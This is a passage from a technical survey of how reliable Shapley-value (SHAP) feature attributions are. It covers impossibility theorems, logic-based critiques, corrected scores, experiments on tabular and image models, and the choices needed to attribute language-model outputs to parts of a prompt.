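$$\text{Spec} = \inf_{f \in F_0} \bigl[1 - h(\Phi(f))\bigr], \qquad \text{Sens} = \inf_{f \in F_1} h(\Phi(f))$$

where inf means the lowest value over the whole class. The test has to work for every model in the class, as a medical test has to work for every kind of patient. Someone who ignores the attributions and rejects with a fixed probability t gets a specificity of 1 − t and a sensitivity of t. Bilodeau and colleagues call this random guessing.

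The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is Shapley's efficiency property, with attributions that sum to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the baseline. Linearity is narrower here than the Shapley property of the same name. It requires only that when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Interventional SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along the path from the baseline to the input.

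Bilodeau and colleagues also make two assumptions. The first is that the feature takes a continuous range of values that extends beyond the neighbourhood in question, and that the baseline puts some probability on that outer part. A single training example there is enough. The second is that the class of models is rich. Whatever behaviour near x the auditor wants to test for, the class must contain the models that behave that way near x and follow simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. For every complete and linear method and every test h, it then follows that

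$$\text{Spec} \le 1 - \text{Sens}$$

which is no better than random guessing.

### Why the proof works

Suppose a model f has one feature, income in thousands, and the baseline is a single reference applicant who earns 20. By completeness, income's attribution for an applicant who earns 50 is f(50) − f(20). Suppose three such models all output 0 at an income of 20 and 1 at an income of 50, but between 45 and 55 one is flat, one rises and one falls. Income gets an attribution of +1 in all three, so the attribution doesn't show whether a small raise would help the applicant.

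Conversely, if the flat model's output at 20 changes from 0 to 3, the attribution drops from +1 to −2, although the model's output stays the same for anyone who earns about 50.

When the baseline is a whole population, Bilodeau and colleagues adjust the model's slope outside the neighbourhood of x until the average output is what they need. For several features, they add up one-feature functions, and linearity lets them adjust each one separately, so they can combine any behaviour near x with any attribution. They acknowledge that some different models must share attributions, because attributions only summarise a model, but they show that two such models can differ in exactly the respect the auditor wants to test.

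The bound follows because F₀ and F₁ each contain a model for which every attribution is zero. The test receives the same list for both models and returns the same number t, so its specificity is at most 1 − t and its sensitivity is at most t.

The theorem covers two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, where a person wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature would improve their result. The other is the search for spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that should not affect a diagnosis. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that the model's slope at x is more reliable than SHAP for very small changes, because the slope doesn't depend on the model's behaviour at a distant baseline.

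They also analyse the most direct method, which is to change the feature repeatedly and see whether the output moves. If the model ignores the feature, the output never moves, so there are no false alarms. Let δ be the range of changes, ε the smallest response worth detecting and L a limit on the steepness of the model. In their informal statement, n random changes to a single feature give a sensitivity of

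$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five changes are enough for a sensitivity of 92 per cent. The number of model runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90 per cent takes about 20,000 runs. Computing exact Shapley values for ten features takes more, about 100,000 runs if each of the 1,024 coalitions is averaged over 100 baseline rows.

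### Wrong signs in a simple family of models

A worst case might be very rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate an average over models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where the power n is fixed and at least 2, and the coefficient a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They explain the output at x = 1. The slope there is na − 1, which is positive when a is above 1/n. The attribution is a(1 − m) − 1, where m is the average of xⁿ over the baseline and lies between 1/2 and 1. It is positive only when a is above 1/(1 − m).

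For any a between these two thresholds, raising x raises the output but x has a negative attribution. The lower threshold is at most 1/2 and the upper is more than 2, so a falls between them at least 28 per cent of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues state that the sign is wrong for 25 to 50 per cent of models. With n = 2 and m = 0.6, for example, the share is 30 per cent.

However, the calculation's formula for the attribution is correct only if x averages zero over the baseline, which the formal statement doesn't require. With n = 2, m = 0.6 and a baseline average of 0.7, the upper threshold falls from 2.5 to 0.75, and the share of wrong signs falls to about 8 per cent. Wrong signs can clearly be common even among very simple models, but how common depends heavily on the baseline.

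### Limits of the theorem

The theorem concerns the worst model in a rich class, but an auditor usually has one trained model, which may be much better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that most attribution methods get linear models right, and they ran experiments on trained networks because the theory can't rule out that training produces helpful structure. They prove the theorem only for the interventional form of SHAP. They expect a similar result for the conditional form, but it would need a different proof because a conditional attribution can depend on other features' functions when features are correlated.

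For language models, the assumption of a continuous range matters more. Bilodeau and colleagues say that their proof would extend to discrete features with more than a few distinct values. A sentence in a prompt has only two, present or absent. If such features do not interact, each one's Shapley value equals the effect of removing it. The counterexamples in the proof are all sums of one-feature functions, so none would mislead an auditor who deletes sentences.

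The problem returns when features interact. Suppose the null hypothesis is that deleting A changes nothing, and the alternative is that deleting A ends the harm. The null is true in the either-suffices game and the alternative is true in the both-needed game, but the scores are 1/2 and 1/2 in both. A test based on the scores alone cannot distinguish the two games, so its specificity is again at most 1 minus its sensitivity. This argument does not require a continuous range, only that either game could describe the model. Both can easily arise in language models, since two instructions may work only in combination and two copies of a false claim may be interchangeable.

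Bilodeau and colleagues' example of a risky inference is closer to this on-off case. They criticise the inference, made in a study of clinical trials, that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. A trial either uses a criterion or drops it, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. The inference is still unsafe because opposite effects can cancel, as they did for the prompt line that asked for dry humour.

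Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend the negative results in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could plausibly be. By this standard, SHAP is not informative about decision trees in general, and slopes are not informative about differentiable functions in general. The second finding is compatible with Bilodeau and colleagues' preference for slopes because the two papers address different questions. The slope at x describes the model very close to x but leaves its behaviour elsewhere almost entirely open. Günther and colleagues also derive conditions under which explanations are informative, and discuss how to modify explanation methods to meet them. To rely on such a guarantee, an auditor needs some independent reason to believe that the function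 is simple.

### Credit for a feature that played no part

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) use formal logic to make a different criticism of exact Shapley values. They define an abductive explanation as a set of features that, when fixed, guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take, and from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

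One of their examples is a function of three yes-or-no features, described here as an invented lending rule to make it easier to follow. The bank looks only at the repayment record if the applicant is an existing customer, and only at an outside credit check otherwise. The output is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal.

An existing customer with a bad record and a good credit check applies, and the bank refuses. Being a customer and having a bad record guarantee the refusal between them, and no other minimal set does, so the credit check is irrelevant. To calculate Shapley values, Huang and Marques-Silva treat all eight possible applicants as equally likely and let v(S) be the average output over those who match this applicant on the features in S. With M for membership, R for the record and C for the credit check, that gives

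| Coalition | none | M | R | C | MR | MC | RC | MRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The credit check adds 1/4 to the empty coalition, nothing to M, 1/4 to R and nothing to MR. Its Shapley value is therefore

$$\phi_C = \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac16\cdot 0 + \tfrac16\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac13\cdot 0 = \tfrac18$$

Membership gets −1/4 and the record −3/8. The bank never looked at this applicant's credit check, but the check gets credit all the same.

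The opposite error occurs with a customer who has a good record and a good credit check and gets the loan. Membership is relevant because, together with a good record, it guarantees the loan. But learning that the applicant is a customer raises the average output by 1/4 if only the record is known, lowers it by 1/4 if only the credit check is known, and otherwise makes no difference. The two changes cancel, so membership's Shapley value is exactly zero.

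Huang and Marques-Silva used a computer to go through Boolean functions (yes-or-no inputs and outputs) of three and four features. They found four-feature classifiers for which, at the same input, Shapley values give credit to an irrelevant feature and none to a relevant one. Later papers gave general proofs. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs functions in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that functions with both of these errors exist for every even number of features from four upwards, and that an irrelevant feature can have the largest score. *The Explanation Game* (2025) describes how to choose the numbers at the ends of a decision tree's branches so that the only two influential features score zero while two others get the credit.

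A defender of Shapley values can answer that the score of 1/8 is correct given how v is defined. A good credit check does raise the chance of a loan for an applicant about whom the bank knows nothing else. The score doesn't violate the null player property either, for the same reason as with the unused age column. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't help the many people who would read the score as a reason for this particular refusal.

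### Corrected scores

Létoffé and colleagues, who include both Huang and Marques-Silva, put the blame on the value function and not on Shapley's formula. Their example is a small regression tree, a model that outputs numbers, with two yes-or-no features:

| x₁, x₂ | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | −1/2 | 3/2 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), the first feature alone fixes the output at 1, yet its Shapley value is 0. Knowing it raises the average output from 3/4 to 1 if nothing else is known and lowers it from 5/4 to 1 if the second feature is known, and these two changes cancel. The second feature therefore gets the whole 1/4 difference between the output and its overall average.

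Létoffé and colleagues replace the average with a yes-or-no question. First they decide which outputs are close enough to the original to count as the same. Then they set

$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing } S \text{ always keeps the output the same} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and apply Shapley's formula as usual. If outputs less than 0.5 apart count as the same, the first feature of the regression tree gets 1 and the second gets 0. The refused loan applicant gets 1/2 for membership, 1/2 for the record and 0 for the credit check. For the successful applicant, the record gets 2/3 and the other two get 1/6 each, the same split as for the beetle. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a corrected score is zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant, which removes every failure of the kind Huang and Marques-Silva reported.

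Huang and Marques-Silva had already argued that any score with this guarantee would be hard to compute, because computing it would also decide which features are relevant. Létoffé and colleagues confirm that their scores are NP-hard to compute (in practice, too slow for large cases) for some logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values are fast to compute. The value function v_a(S) also drops to 0 if a single replacement changes the output, however unusual that replacement is, and with free text there is nearly always one that does. For a language model, most parts of a prompt would probably count as relevant.

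A version that needs less computation, called sSHAP, runs the existing SHAP software on a modified model that outputs 1 when the original output stays the same and 0 when it changes. In a test on six decision trees from the earlier work, with 112 inputs in all, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times and sSHAP never did. But these trees were already known to cause problems, and the modification has almost no effect on a model that outputs only 0 or 1. In the loan example, it would change the credit check's score from 1/8 to −1/8.

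Even the full correction doesn't distinguish the both-needed game from the either-suffices game. Guaranteeing the harm requires fixing both features in the first game and only one, whichever it is, in the second, and each feature scores 1/2 in both games. Corrected scores are better for judging whether a feature could have mattered to a given output, but an auditor still has to delete the feature to find out what deleting it would do.

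### The additivity critique

Kumar and colleagues object to the additivity axiom, which the corrected scores retain. They agree that Shapley values make sense for a linear model with independent features, where each feature gets its coefficient times its distance from the average. They then consider a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. If any feature is absent, the expected product is zero, so v is zero for every coalition except the full one. Each of the d features therefore gets f(x)/d, whatever its value.

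When a model multiplies three features with values of 10, 0.1 and 2, the output is 2 and each feature scores 2/3. Adding 1 to the second feature would raise the output to 22, while adding 1 to the first would raise it only to 2.2. The equal scores don't reflect this difference. Kumar and colleagues compare the result with a cruder rule that drops additivity and splits the output equally among all features that have any effect. In a linear model, that rule would give every such feature the same score, regardless of its coefficient. For someone who wants to know which change would move the prediction most, they consider Shapley values as uninformative about the product as the cruder rule is about the linear model.

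The equal split is easier to defend as a division of credit. The product is the both-needed game with three players, and resetting any one feature to its average removes the whole output. Doubling any one feature also doubles the output, so their proportional effects are equal too. The objection does hold for fixed steps, such as one more year of employment or another thousand in income.

Kumar and colleagues also question comparing an output with the baseline average, as Shapley values do, because there may be no one who receives that average. In the loan example the average is 1/2, but the bank either grants a loan or refuses it. A refused applicant wants to know why the bank didn't accept them. An accepted applicant is a more natural baseline, although the auditor then has to justify the choice of applicant.

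Part of their case rests on user studies, which found problems that exact calculation would not fix. In one study, many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP scores represent and still used them to judge whether a model was ready for use. Another found no evidence that SHAP helped people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

Létoffé and colleagues reply to earlier critics, including Kumar and colleagues, that most of the reported limitations come from the available software, not the theory. That explanation doesn't fit the product example, which uses exact values and independent features. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general measure of feature importance, and recommend methods designed for particular uses. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend, based on their theorem, defining the task precisely and then looking for a method that addresses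 it directly.

### Rankings that have to survive retraining

The proofs so far concern a single fixed model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider retraining the same kind of model with a different random seed. They want a ranking of features to be faithful (it matches the model's own attributions), stable (it stays the same after retraining) and complete (it ranks every pair, with no ties). Completeness here does not mean efficiency.

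Caraker and colleagues prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be accurate for each model, stable across training runs and free of ties. If two features are nearly interchangeable, one training run may produce a model that relies more on the first and another run a model that relies more on the second. A stable ranking without ties puts the same feature ahead both times, so it is wrong about one of the two models. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. This confirms that the conclusion follows from the premises, but whether two features swap places in a given application has to be tested. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent showed unstable rankings. They recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the order isn't consistent.

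The paper, a preprint, wrongly describes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, though SHAP has both. The paper's claim that SHAP-based audits for proxy discrimination are "provably unreliable" when features are correlated is also too strong for an audit of one deployed model, because that model's exact attributions don't depend on what another training run might have produced. The result matters more when a lender retrains its model every few months but keeps citing the ranking from the first audit.

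## Experiments on tabular and image models

Proofs about the worst case don't establish how often it occurs, so researchers test this by training models on tables and images and comparing the Shapley values with something they already know about the model or the data. Many of these experiments use correlated features, because calculating Shapley values for them involves running the model on inputs unlike anything in its training data.

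### Inputs the model never met

Interventional Shapley values are calculated from inputs that mix one person's features with other people's. Frye, Rowat and Feige point out that with census records, these mixtures can be impossible. For example, the analyst might keep the marital status of someone who has never married but copy "husband" from the relationship column of another row. The model then has to predict the income of a never-married husband. Nobody like that appeared in the training data, so training did nothing to make this prediction sensible, but it counts towards the average as much as any other.

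The problem is worse for images, because keeping some pixels of a handwritten 7 and filling in the others from a 3 produces an image that looks like neither digit. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues did this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their network made sensible predictions only when nearly all the original pixels were present, so the interventional scores came mostly from the few coalitions that kept nearly all of them.

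A small example shows how far the scores can drift. Suppose that two columns, x₁ and x₂, always match in the data and average 0. One model is f = x₁ and another is g = 4x₁ − 3x₂. Whenever the columns match, g equals 4x₁ − 3x₁, which is x₁, so the two models give every real case the same output. Take a case at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline:

| Coalition | none | x₁ | x₂ | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
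| f, interventional | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| g, interventional | 0 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| f or g, conditional | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under g, x₁ adds 4 whether it is added to the empty coalition or after x₂, so its interventional value is 4. The interventional value of x₂ is −3. Under f, the interventional values of x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0. The conditional values are 1/2 and 1/2 for both models, because each column determines the other.

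The 3 is arbitrary. For any number k, the model x₁ + k(x₁ − x₂) fits the data equally well and has interventional values of 1 + k and −k, so two training runs could end up with different values of k. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) makes the same point about models that are constant within each cell of a grid. Changing such a model in the cells away from the line x₁ = x₂ changes its SHAP values but not its predictions on the line.

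The values 4 and −3 still correctly describe g as a program. The −3 will matter a great deal if a new supplier starts filling in one of the columns and the two columns stop matching. But for someone explaining last year's decisions, the −3 describes behaviour that never occurred.

### Outliers, abalone and incomes

In 2020, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues tested whether unrealistic inputs lead to wrong explanations. Their clearest experiment used synthetic data with a known answer, consisting of 10,000 rows with 20 features each. In an ordinary row, all 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden number, either 0 or 1. In the 1 per cent of rows that were outliers, the first five features indicated the opposite value from the other 15. An isolation forest, an outlier detector made of random trees, found every outlier. These rows were outliers because their first five features disagreed with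 the rest, so the researchers counted an explanation as wrong unless it gave those five the highest scores.

Interventional values were wrong for a quarter of the outliers when the readings had very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values were wrong far less often at every noise level. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues calculated both from the known distributions, so poor estimates of the conditional distribution can't explain the difference.

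They attribute the errors to uncontrolled behaviour on spliced inputs, but the forest seems to have behaved properly. A row that mixes readings of 0 with readings of 1 is an outlier, even if an analyst made it by splicing. A better detector wouldn't have prevented the errors, because the procedure itself creates outliers from the 15 normal features, which can then receive some of the credit.

Real data usually has no known correct attribution, so the experimenters looked for other signs of error. They trained a network to predict whether an abalone, a kind of shellfish, was older or younger than the median, and it was right 78 per cent of the time. Its inputs were eight physical measurements, most of them closely correlated weights and lengths. Averaged over the dataset, a feature's score should be its share of the model's accuracy. One measurement had a large negative interventional score,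 as if the model would do better without it, while the conditional scores stayed positive.

In another check, the researchers trained a random forest to predict whether someone had taken LSD, based on ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the answers and credited each answer with the average gain in accuracy from adding it. These credits agreed with the original forest's conditional Shapley values. This is good evidence that conditional values show which answers predict LSD use, but not that they show how the original forest used those answers.

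The census experiment, in which retraining reduced the interventional value for sex to zero, is the most relevant to audits. The data covered about 49,000 people and 13 features, and the network predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000. The retrained version was as accurate as the original, at 85 per cent, and had similar conditional values. An auditor can conclude from the zero that the model no longer responds to the sex column, but not that it treats men and women alike, because entries such as "husband" still indicate a person's sex. More generally, a model's owner can manipulate explanations that rely on perturbed inputs to hide what the model uses.

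*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) repeated the census test with a model built to be biased and a retrained version that made the same predictions on over 99 per cent of test cases. The paper's remedy is to multiply each output by the probability density of the input, so that rare combinations of features have little effect on the scores. Taufiq and colleagues found a case where a version of this remedy fails. If x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal features and the model is exp(x₁²/2), multiplying by the density cancels x₁, so the only feature the model uses gets a score of zero.

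Conditional values also have a practical drawback, because the analyst needs a second model to estimate them. In the 2020 experiments, the best estimator had a mean squared error of 0.0441 on the drug data, against 0.0634 for interventional splicing and a lowest possible error of 0.0436. The conditional value minimises this error by construction, so these results show only that the estimator works, not that it estimates the right thing. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies networks pre-trained for tabular data to the same estimation problem. Better estimates may not help analysts, however. In the audit described in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, the conditional variant made analysts significantly more confident but no more accurate.

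### Keeping to realistic inputs

In 2023, Taufiq and colleagues proposed ManifoldShap, a compromise that discards inputs outside a region where real data lie. They tested it on two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that used only the first. For each of 500 cases, they checked which feature got the larger score.

Interventional values ranked the right feature first every time. ManifoldShap ranked the unused feature first in 4 per cent of cases, and conditional values did so in more than 30 per cent. Taufiq and colleagues then changed the model outside a region containing 99.9 per cent of the data, which left its test error at zero. After the change, interventional values ranked the previously unused feature first in more than half the cases, and ManifoldShap did so in about 10 per cent. The changed model does use that feature, but only on inputs that almost never occur. Calling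 the interventional result an error therefore assumes that the auditor doesn't care about those inputs, which is reasonable for most audits but not for one that looks for hidden triggers.

The experiments also used two real datasets, the records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida and crime figures for American communities. In each, a manipulated classifier used only race to make its decisions on real records. Interventional values ranked an irrelevant column first more often than they ranked race first. Conditional values did too, because the irrelevant columns correlated with race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most records and never ranked an irrelevant column first.

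In these tests ManifoldShap could use the correct region, Z, but an auditor has to estimate it. Changes to the model inside Z can also still alter the scores a great deal. Making Z smaller protects against more of the model's odd behaviour but moves the scores further from the interventional ones. In one test, when Taufiq and colleagues shrank Z until it held only 80 per cent of the data, the scores of an unused feature no longer centred on zero. With a correlation of 0.99 between features, real data fill such a thin strip that ManifoldShap behaved much like the conditional method. It therefore works least well for nearly identical columns, which might be the main case an auditor wants it for.

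### Recourse and spurious features

In 2022, Bilodeau and colleagues followed their theorem with tests of networks trained on eight standard datasets. Five were tabular, covering wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in E. coli and abalone age. The other three were the image collections MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and explained every network's predictions on the same 20 test examples.

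In the recourse test, the task is to determine whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the model's output. To find the true answer for, say, an applicant's income, the experimenters made 20 copies of the applicant, with incomes spread up to 10 per cent of the data's income range either side of the real one. The true answer was "raise" if the average output was higher for the raised incomes than for the lowered ones. The answer inferred from the attribution was "raise" if income's score exceeded a threshold.

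The test for spurious features is whether the output is sensitive to a feature at all. The experimenters measured how much the output varied across the 20 copies and called the model sensitive if this variation was greater than in 80 per cent of reference cases. To infer sensitivity from the attribution, they used the absolute value of its score. In both tests, they plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate at 40 thresholds. Random guessing gives a diagonal line on such a plot.

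The curves for SHAP and integrated gradients stayed near the diagonal in almost every experiment. Three local methods did better on some of the tabular datasets, sometimes much better: plain gradients (the slope of the output at the example), SmoothGrad (the average slope over slightly altered copies of the example) and LIME (a simple linear model fitted around the example). In many other cases they too did no better than guessing, and on images every method was close to random. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simple enough for the slope at one point to describe the model's behaviour nearby.

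Part of the poor result for recourse probably comes from treating the sign of a score as the direction in which to change the feature. Suppose a model adds 2 for each unit of income, and an applicant earns one unit less than average. Income's SHAP value is −2, yet raising the applicant's income would raise the output. The rule gives the wrong answer for everyone with below-average income, who might be half the applicants, even though the model is linear. Dividing the score by the applicant's difference from the average recovers the slope of 2, which gradients and LIME give directly. The size of a score is also misleading, since income scores zero for anyone with an average income, however sensitive the model is to it.

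This is still a fair test of common practice, because Bilodeau and colleagues took their interpretation of the scores from published work. A more careful analyst would plot a feature's scores against its values for many people. That would be enough for a model without interactions, but *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses the function x + xy to illustrate what a Shapley value alone can't capture. If x and y are independent and average zero, the interventional Shapley value of y is xy/2. Plotted against y, the scores rise for people with a positive x and fall for people with a negative x, but the plot doesn't show that the direction depends on x.

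The image results are weaker evidence against SHAP in particular. The test covered ten single pixels per example, while the SHAP software for images hides whole blocks of pixels at a time. An auditor checking whether a watermark affected a diagnosis would ask about the whole watermark.

In later work on recourse in lending, *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) points out that some refused applicants could get the loan by changing one feature, others would have to change several, and some could not get it whatever they did. SHAP and LIME produce a list of important features for all of them. Even with scores for unchangeable features set to zero, the list doesn't show applicants in the last group that they can't get the loan. Refused applicants want to know what would change the decision, so the paper proposes scoring each feature by whether changing it would do so.

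### Benchmarks with a known answer

Several newer studies build datasets for which the right attribution is known in advance. They define "right" differently, and the choice of definition can determine which method performs best.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, tested nine widely used methods on black-and-white images, tables and time series, and report significant limitations. Their approach extends FunnyBirds, an earlier set of computer-drawn birds made from separate parts. An experimenter can redraw a bird without its wings instead of covering them with a grey patch that confuses the model, which largely avoids the problem of unrealistic inputs. But Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define a part's true importance as its removal effect, the drop in output when that part alone is missing. If a bird's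 beak and its feet are each enough to identify the species, both have a true importance of zero by this standard, so exact Shapley values would count as wrong for giving each of them half the credit.

*AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses tables in which most of the columns are pure noise. For linear data, the benchmark defines the true attribution as each coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, ignoring the sign. Exact SHAP on the true rule would match this. For non-linear data, the benchmark uses the slope times the input, which favours gradient-based methods, including the one the paper proposes. The linear part is therefore the fairer test of SHAP.

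Attributions for correlated features need another standard of correctness. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes tests on 50 features in ten groups of five, with correlations within each group from 0 to 0.95. The benchmark counts an equal split within a group as correct because the five features have the same role in generating the data. The paper acknowledges that this assumes credit should be split evenly, which is what its own method, DASH, is designed to do. But if a trained model uses one feature and ignores another that is highly correlated with it, an uneven attribution describes that model accurately.

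Shapley methods have also done well when tested against known answers. *ShapBPT* (2026) divides a photograph along its natural boundaries before calculating Shapley values, then compares the highlighted area with a hand-drawn outline of the object. It separated objects from their backgrounds better than other image explainers in this comparison. However, the outline shows where the object is, and the model may rely on a different part of the image. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a perfect explanation would highlight the water and score badly.

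Sarpong and Commey consider SHAP best suited to tabular models, mainly because TreeSHAP, the version for models made of decision trees, calculates exact Shapley values quickly. Audits of tree models therefore have no sampling error. Sarpong and Commey advise reporting interventional values by default and discussing conditional ones where columns are structurally related. That seems sensible, provided the auditor also explains which question each set of values is used to answer.

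### A ranking that passed one test and failed another

In *Illusion of Explainability*, Tahiliani, Mathur and colleagues (2026) ran one of the more thorough recent checks, on a network that identifies crops in France from satellite images. The dataset includes ten bands of light, from visible colours to short-wave infrared, and neighbouring bands carry much of the same information. The researchers ranked the bands by Shapley value and tested the ranking on the trained network. In the deletion test they removed bands from the top of the ranking downwards, and in the insertion test they added them in the same order to an input with every band missing. If the ranking is good, the probability the network gives the correct crop falls quickly during deletion and rises quickly during insertion. The table gives the average height of the probability curve, so low numbers are good for deletion and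 high numbers are good for insertion.

| Replacement for a missing band | Deletion, Shapley | Deletion, random order | Insertion, Shapley | Insertion, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.074 | 0.245 | 0.641 | 0.246 |
| The band's average | 0.225 | 0.343 | 0.472 | 0.352 |
| The same band from another place | 0.250 | 0.324 | 0.386 | 0.326 |

The Shapley ranking beat a random order every time, but its lead in the insertion test shrank from about 0.40 when features were replaced with zeros to 0.06 when the replacements looked like real data. The experimenters had also used zeros to calculate the Shapley values, which partly explains the larger lead. GradientSHAP, a faster SHAP method that uses gradients, did no better than a random order when the replacements were zeros. The rank correlation between its rankings and the sampled Shapley values averaged only 0.09, but rose to 0.57 when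 Tahiliani and colleagues trained a network on transformed, uncorrelated bands.

They then trained new networks from scratch on only the five highest-ranked bands or only the five lowest. They did this with the rankings from two versions of the original network, which were equally accurate and had been trained with the same code and random seed. The two rankings shared four of their top five bands. The top five gave significantly worse results than the bottom five under the first version's ranking, but significantly better results under the second's. A likely reason is that the bands are redundant. By one measure of independent information, every possible set of five is equivalent to only 1.4 to 2.6 separate signals, so almost any five are enough.

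Retraining measures which bands are necessary for the task, but a deployed network may rely heavily on a band that a new network could do without. The reversal therefore doesn't show that the Shapley values were wrong about either original network. But companies also use such rankings to decide which columns to collect or drop. Tahiliani and colleagues' ranking passed the usual tests but would have been little help with that decision. A company that drops a column because of its score also needs to test the retrained model.

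## Choices that define an attribution for a language model

A crop classifier takes a fixed list of inputs and returns a probability for each crop, whereas a language model takes text of any length and returns more text. Before auditors can say which part of a prompt caused a reply, they have to decide how to divide the prompt, what to put in place of removed parts, and how to turn the reply into a number.

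### The unit of credit

An attribution can score each input token separately, but some tokens are only fragments of words, and their scores would be of little use to an auditor. For example, "usty" is one of the eight tokens in "Is this the Krusty Krab?", a question used in Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*. The post, which defends Shapley values for language models, suggests switching groups of tokens on and off together, up to whole sentences or paragraphs.

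*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) describes ConceptX, a method that gives credit only to words with substantial meaning and skips function words such as "the". This leaves fewer words to score, but small words can carry an instruction. If a company's prompt says "do not insult customers" and the software treats "not" as a function word, "not" can't receive any credit, even though removing it would reverse the instruction.

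The unit can also change during the analysis. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) score large units such as sentences first, then split a few of them into phrases or words. This saves a lot of computation on long prompts. But a paragraph whose phrases have opposite effects may score near zero in the first round, so the auditor may never split it. One of their algorithms removes only units that are close together, so it would never remove two copies of a false claim at opposite ends of a prompt at the same time. Both copies would then score zero, as they do when an auditor deletes them one at a time.

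The choice of unit can change which part of the input ranks first. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to rate the risks described in Wells Fargo's 2024 annual report from 0 to 10, and divided the rating among the headings of the risk section. Under the bank's own seven headings, credit risk scored 2.16, behind economic and market risks at 2.32. When they regrouped the risks under six standard headings, credit risk came first at 3.18, mainly because part of the mortgage section had moved into it. The filing, the model and the total rating of 10 were the same both times. Neither set of headings is wrong, but whether credit risk ranks first depends partly on how the risks are grouped.

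### What replaces absent text

The simplest way to make text absent is to delete it, but this can change more than the auditor intends. Deleting "comedian" from "You are a sharp-tongued comedian" leaves a broken sentence, and deleting "never" from "never insult customers" reverses the instruction. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) points out that deletion also shifts the position of every later token and requires the text to be tokenized again. The paper instead leaves the text in place and blocks the model's attention to it, so that later tokens can't draw on it. *TextGenSHAP* (2023) replaces absent tokens with a padding token, which is a meaningless filler.

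An auditor can also substitute other words. ConceptX can delete a word or replace it with a neutral alternative or an antonym. In an invented example, a chatbot with the "sharp-tongued comedian" instruction insults 90 per cent of complaining customers. Deleting "sharp-tongued" lowers the rate to 60 per cent, and replacing it with "gentle" lowers it to 10 per cent, so the word's removal effect is 0.3 by deletion and 0.8 by antonym. Deletion measures the effect of mentioning a sharp tongue at all, while the antonym measures the difference between a sharp tongue and a gentle one. The auditor has to decide which comparison matters before calculating either.

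A further option is to average over many substitutes. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) does this for one word at a time, with the formula

$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{\tilde{x}_i} p(y \mid \tilde{x}_i,\, x_{-i})\; p(\tilde{x}_i \mid x_{-i})$$

Here y is the model's prediction, x₋ᵢ is the text without word i, and x̃ᵢ is a possible substitute. BERT, a language model trained to fill in masked words, estimates how likely each substitute is. This method applies the conditional value function to a single missing word and has the same drawback. The most likely substitute for "York" after "New" is "York" itself, so the word gets almost no credit even if the model relies on it.

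### How far the altered text is from normal text

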